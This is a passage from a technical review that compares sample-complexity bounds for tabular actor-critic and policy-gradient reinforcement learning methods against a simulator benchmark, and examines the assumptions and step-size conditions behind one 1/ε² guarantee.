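| Rate | Horizon factor | S and A factor | ε factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10³ | 10³ | 10² | 10⁸ |
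| Li and colleagues | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10² | 10¹⁶ |
| Khodadadian and colleagues | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 10²⁵ |
| Hamza and Chen | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10² | 10³⁴ |

In this example, reducing the exponent of ε in the 2021 bound from 3 to 2 would shrink the bound by a factor of ten, while reducing the exponent of the horizon from 11 to 3 would shrink it by a factor of 100 million. Hamza and Chen's bound has the better exponent of ε, but here it is smaller than the 2021 bound only when ε is below 10⁻¹⁰.

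These products compare guarantees, not how many samples the algorithms need in practice. But a better exponent doesn't improve the guarantee at a realistic ε if the other factors outweigh it.

Even with a simulator, some of the excess can be traced by counting powers of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). Estimating a policy's action values to within x by simulating trajectories takes order 1/((1−γ)³x²) samples per state-action pair. In the bound of Chen and Maguluri, x must be of order (1−γ)²ε, which adds four powers to the initial three. The method also needs order 1/(1−γ) rounds, which adds one more. The total is eight, the exponent for Xiao's method. According to Li and colleagues, two later variants reduced the exponent to seven.

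The plug-in method avoids the five extra powers because it draws its samples once and its analysis compares the final policy directly with the optimal one. It can use any sufficiently accurate planner, including natural policy gradient, whose rounds then require computation but no new samples. A method that updates its policy gradually can therefore achieve the benchmark rate.

Jia and Lan reach the same rate by building a policy update into value iteration. Their method also keeps the final policy within a bounded distance of an optimal one, measured for instance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the policy still gives the optimal actions some probability. Ordinary value iteration does not guarantee this, and a policy that gives the best action zero probability is a poor starting point for further learning from the data it generates.

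### Which differences in setting explain the gap

The comparison is partly unfair to actor-critic methods, because many of them run without a simulator and can sample rare state-action pairs only when they occur. But coverage accounts for only SA of the factor S³A⁵, which already assumes that all pairs are visited equally often. The remaining S²A⁴ comes from the algorithm and its analysis. A learner could also count the transitions in the same run and apply the plug-in method, although successive samples would then be dependent.

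Finding rarely visited states is a harder problem, and the simulator benchmark is not the right comparison for it. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) obtains 1/ε² in a setting that requires strategic exploration, with general function approximation. Its algorithm explores by using optimistic estimates of uncertain values. The critic estimates Q* instead of the current policy's values. Its target changes only rarely, and the algorithm resets the policy each time.

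Function approximation is another good reason for a different rate, but it does not explain the large exponents in the bounds of Khodadadian and colleagues and of Hamza and Chen, because those bounds are for the tabular setting.

Memory use also explains little. A tabular critic and variance-reduced Q-learning both store SA values, and variance-reduced Q-learning estimates Q* at the benchmark rate for ε up to 1. The method of Kumar and colleagues can need more memory than the plug-in method, because the buffer in their theorem holds a fixed fraction of all the samples so far. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the buffer holds a million transitions after 100 million steps, while the plug-in method stores at most 100,000 probabilities for 100 states and ten actions. Kumar and colleagues expect a buffer of fixed size to work well enough in practice.

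The error measure often favours the policy-based methods, since several of their guarantees cover only an average loss.

A requirement that the critic be accurate for every policy has a cost of its own. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) determines this cost for average reward with a simulator. If t is the mixing time, the time a policy's run takes to forget its starting state, estimating action values to within x takes

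(St³ + SAt²)/x²

samples in the worst case, up to logarithms. This is a lower bound as well as an upper one. The form suggests a critic that first evaluates the policy's own actions and then looks one step ahead for each alternative. For ten actions and t = 10, the expression is 2,000S/x², compared with 10,000S/x² for the earlier rate SAt³/x².

The lower bound applies to policy-gradient methods that need such a critic in every round, but not to planning with an estimated model. So a better proof can't eliminate all the samples the critic needs, but a different algorithm might avoid them. The sample bound for the complete algorithm also grows with the cube of another problem-dependent constant.

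### One claim, step by step

Hamza and Chen claim the first guarantee of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, for a single-loop actor-critic method under "minimal assumptions". Here ε measures the expected value of the largest difference between Q* and Q^π, where π is the last policy. This is stronger than a guarantee for a randomly chosen round.

This guarantee differs slightly from the benchmark's definition. Q^π(s, a) fixes the first action, so a bad choice in state s affects this value only if the process later returns to s. If no action leads to s with probability above p, a gap of ε in Q allows a loss of up to ε/(γp) from s. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, this bound is 111, more than the largest possible loss of 10. The same proof technique would probably bound the loss from every state, but the theorem doesn't include this.

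The theorem also bounds the error only in expectation. Since it bounds the mean squared error, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability 1−δ, but the number of samples then grows like 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

With the right step sizes, the mean squared error after T samples is of order log(T)/T. Setting this equal to ε² shows that a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² samples, as claimed.

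With constant step sizes, noise leaves some error that never disappears. The error goes to zero if the actor and critic step sizes both shrink like 1/t, but the actor's step size, ω/(t+h), must have ω above 2/(1−γ) to match the 1/ε² benchmark. At γ = 0.9, this threshold is 20. With ω = 10 instead, the bound on the mean squared error falls only like 1/√T, so the number of samples grows like 1/ε⁴.

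The data come from one run of a behaviour policy that takes every action with positive probability. The only assumption about the MDP is that some policy can get from any state to any other. Unlike many earlier results, the theorem requires neither restarts nor conditions on the policies that the algorithm produces. However, the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's has to stay below a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

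Hamza and Chen analyse two critics, and the bounds for both also depend on parameters other than ε. The first critic averages over the policy's next actions, and its bound contains 1/(1−γ)¹⁴ and, assuming equally frequent visits, S⁶A⁶. The second uses importance weights, which raises these factors to 1/(1−γ)¹⁵ and S⁸A¹⁰. They accurately describe the rate as minimax optimal only with respect to ε and the dependence on the other parameters as "likely suboptimal".

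Most of these powers come from the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's. Comparing the theorem with the final sample bound implies a ratio of order (1−γ)⁵p²μ²/(SA), where p is now the behaviour policy's smallest action probability and μ is the share of time it spends in the rarest state. For 100 equally common states, ten equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, this is 10⁻¹⁴. With a ratio this small, the policy hardly moves while the critic learns, much as in a method with two nested loops, although the method counts as "single-timescale" because both step sizes shrink like 1/t. The ratio doesn't depend on ε, so it doesn't change the exponent of 2.
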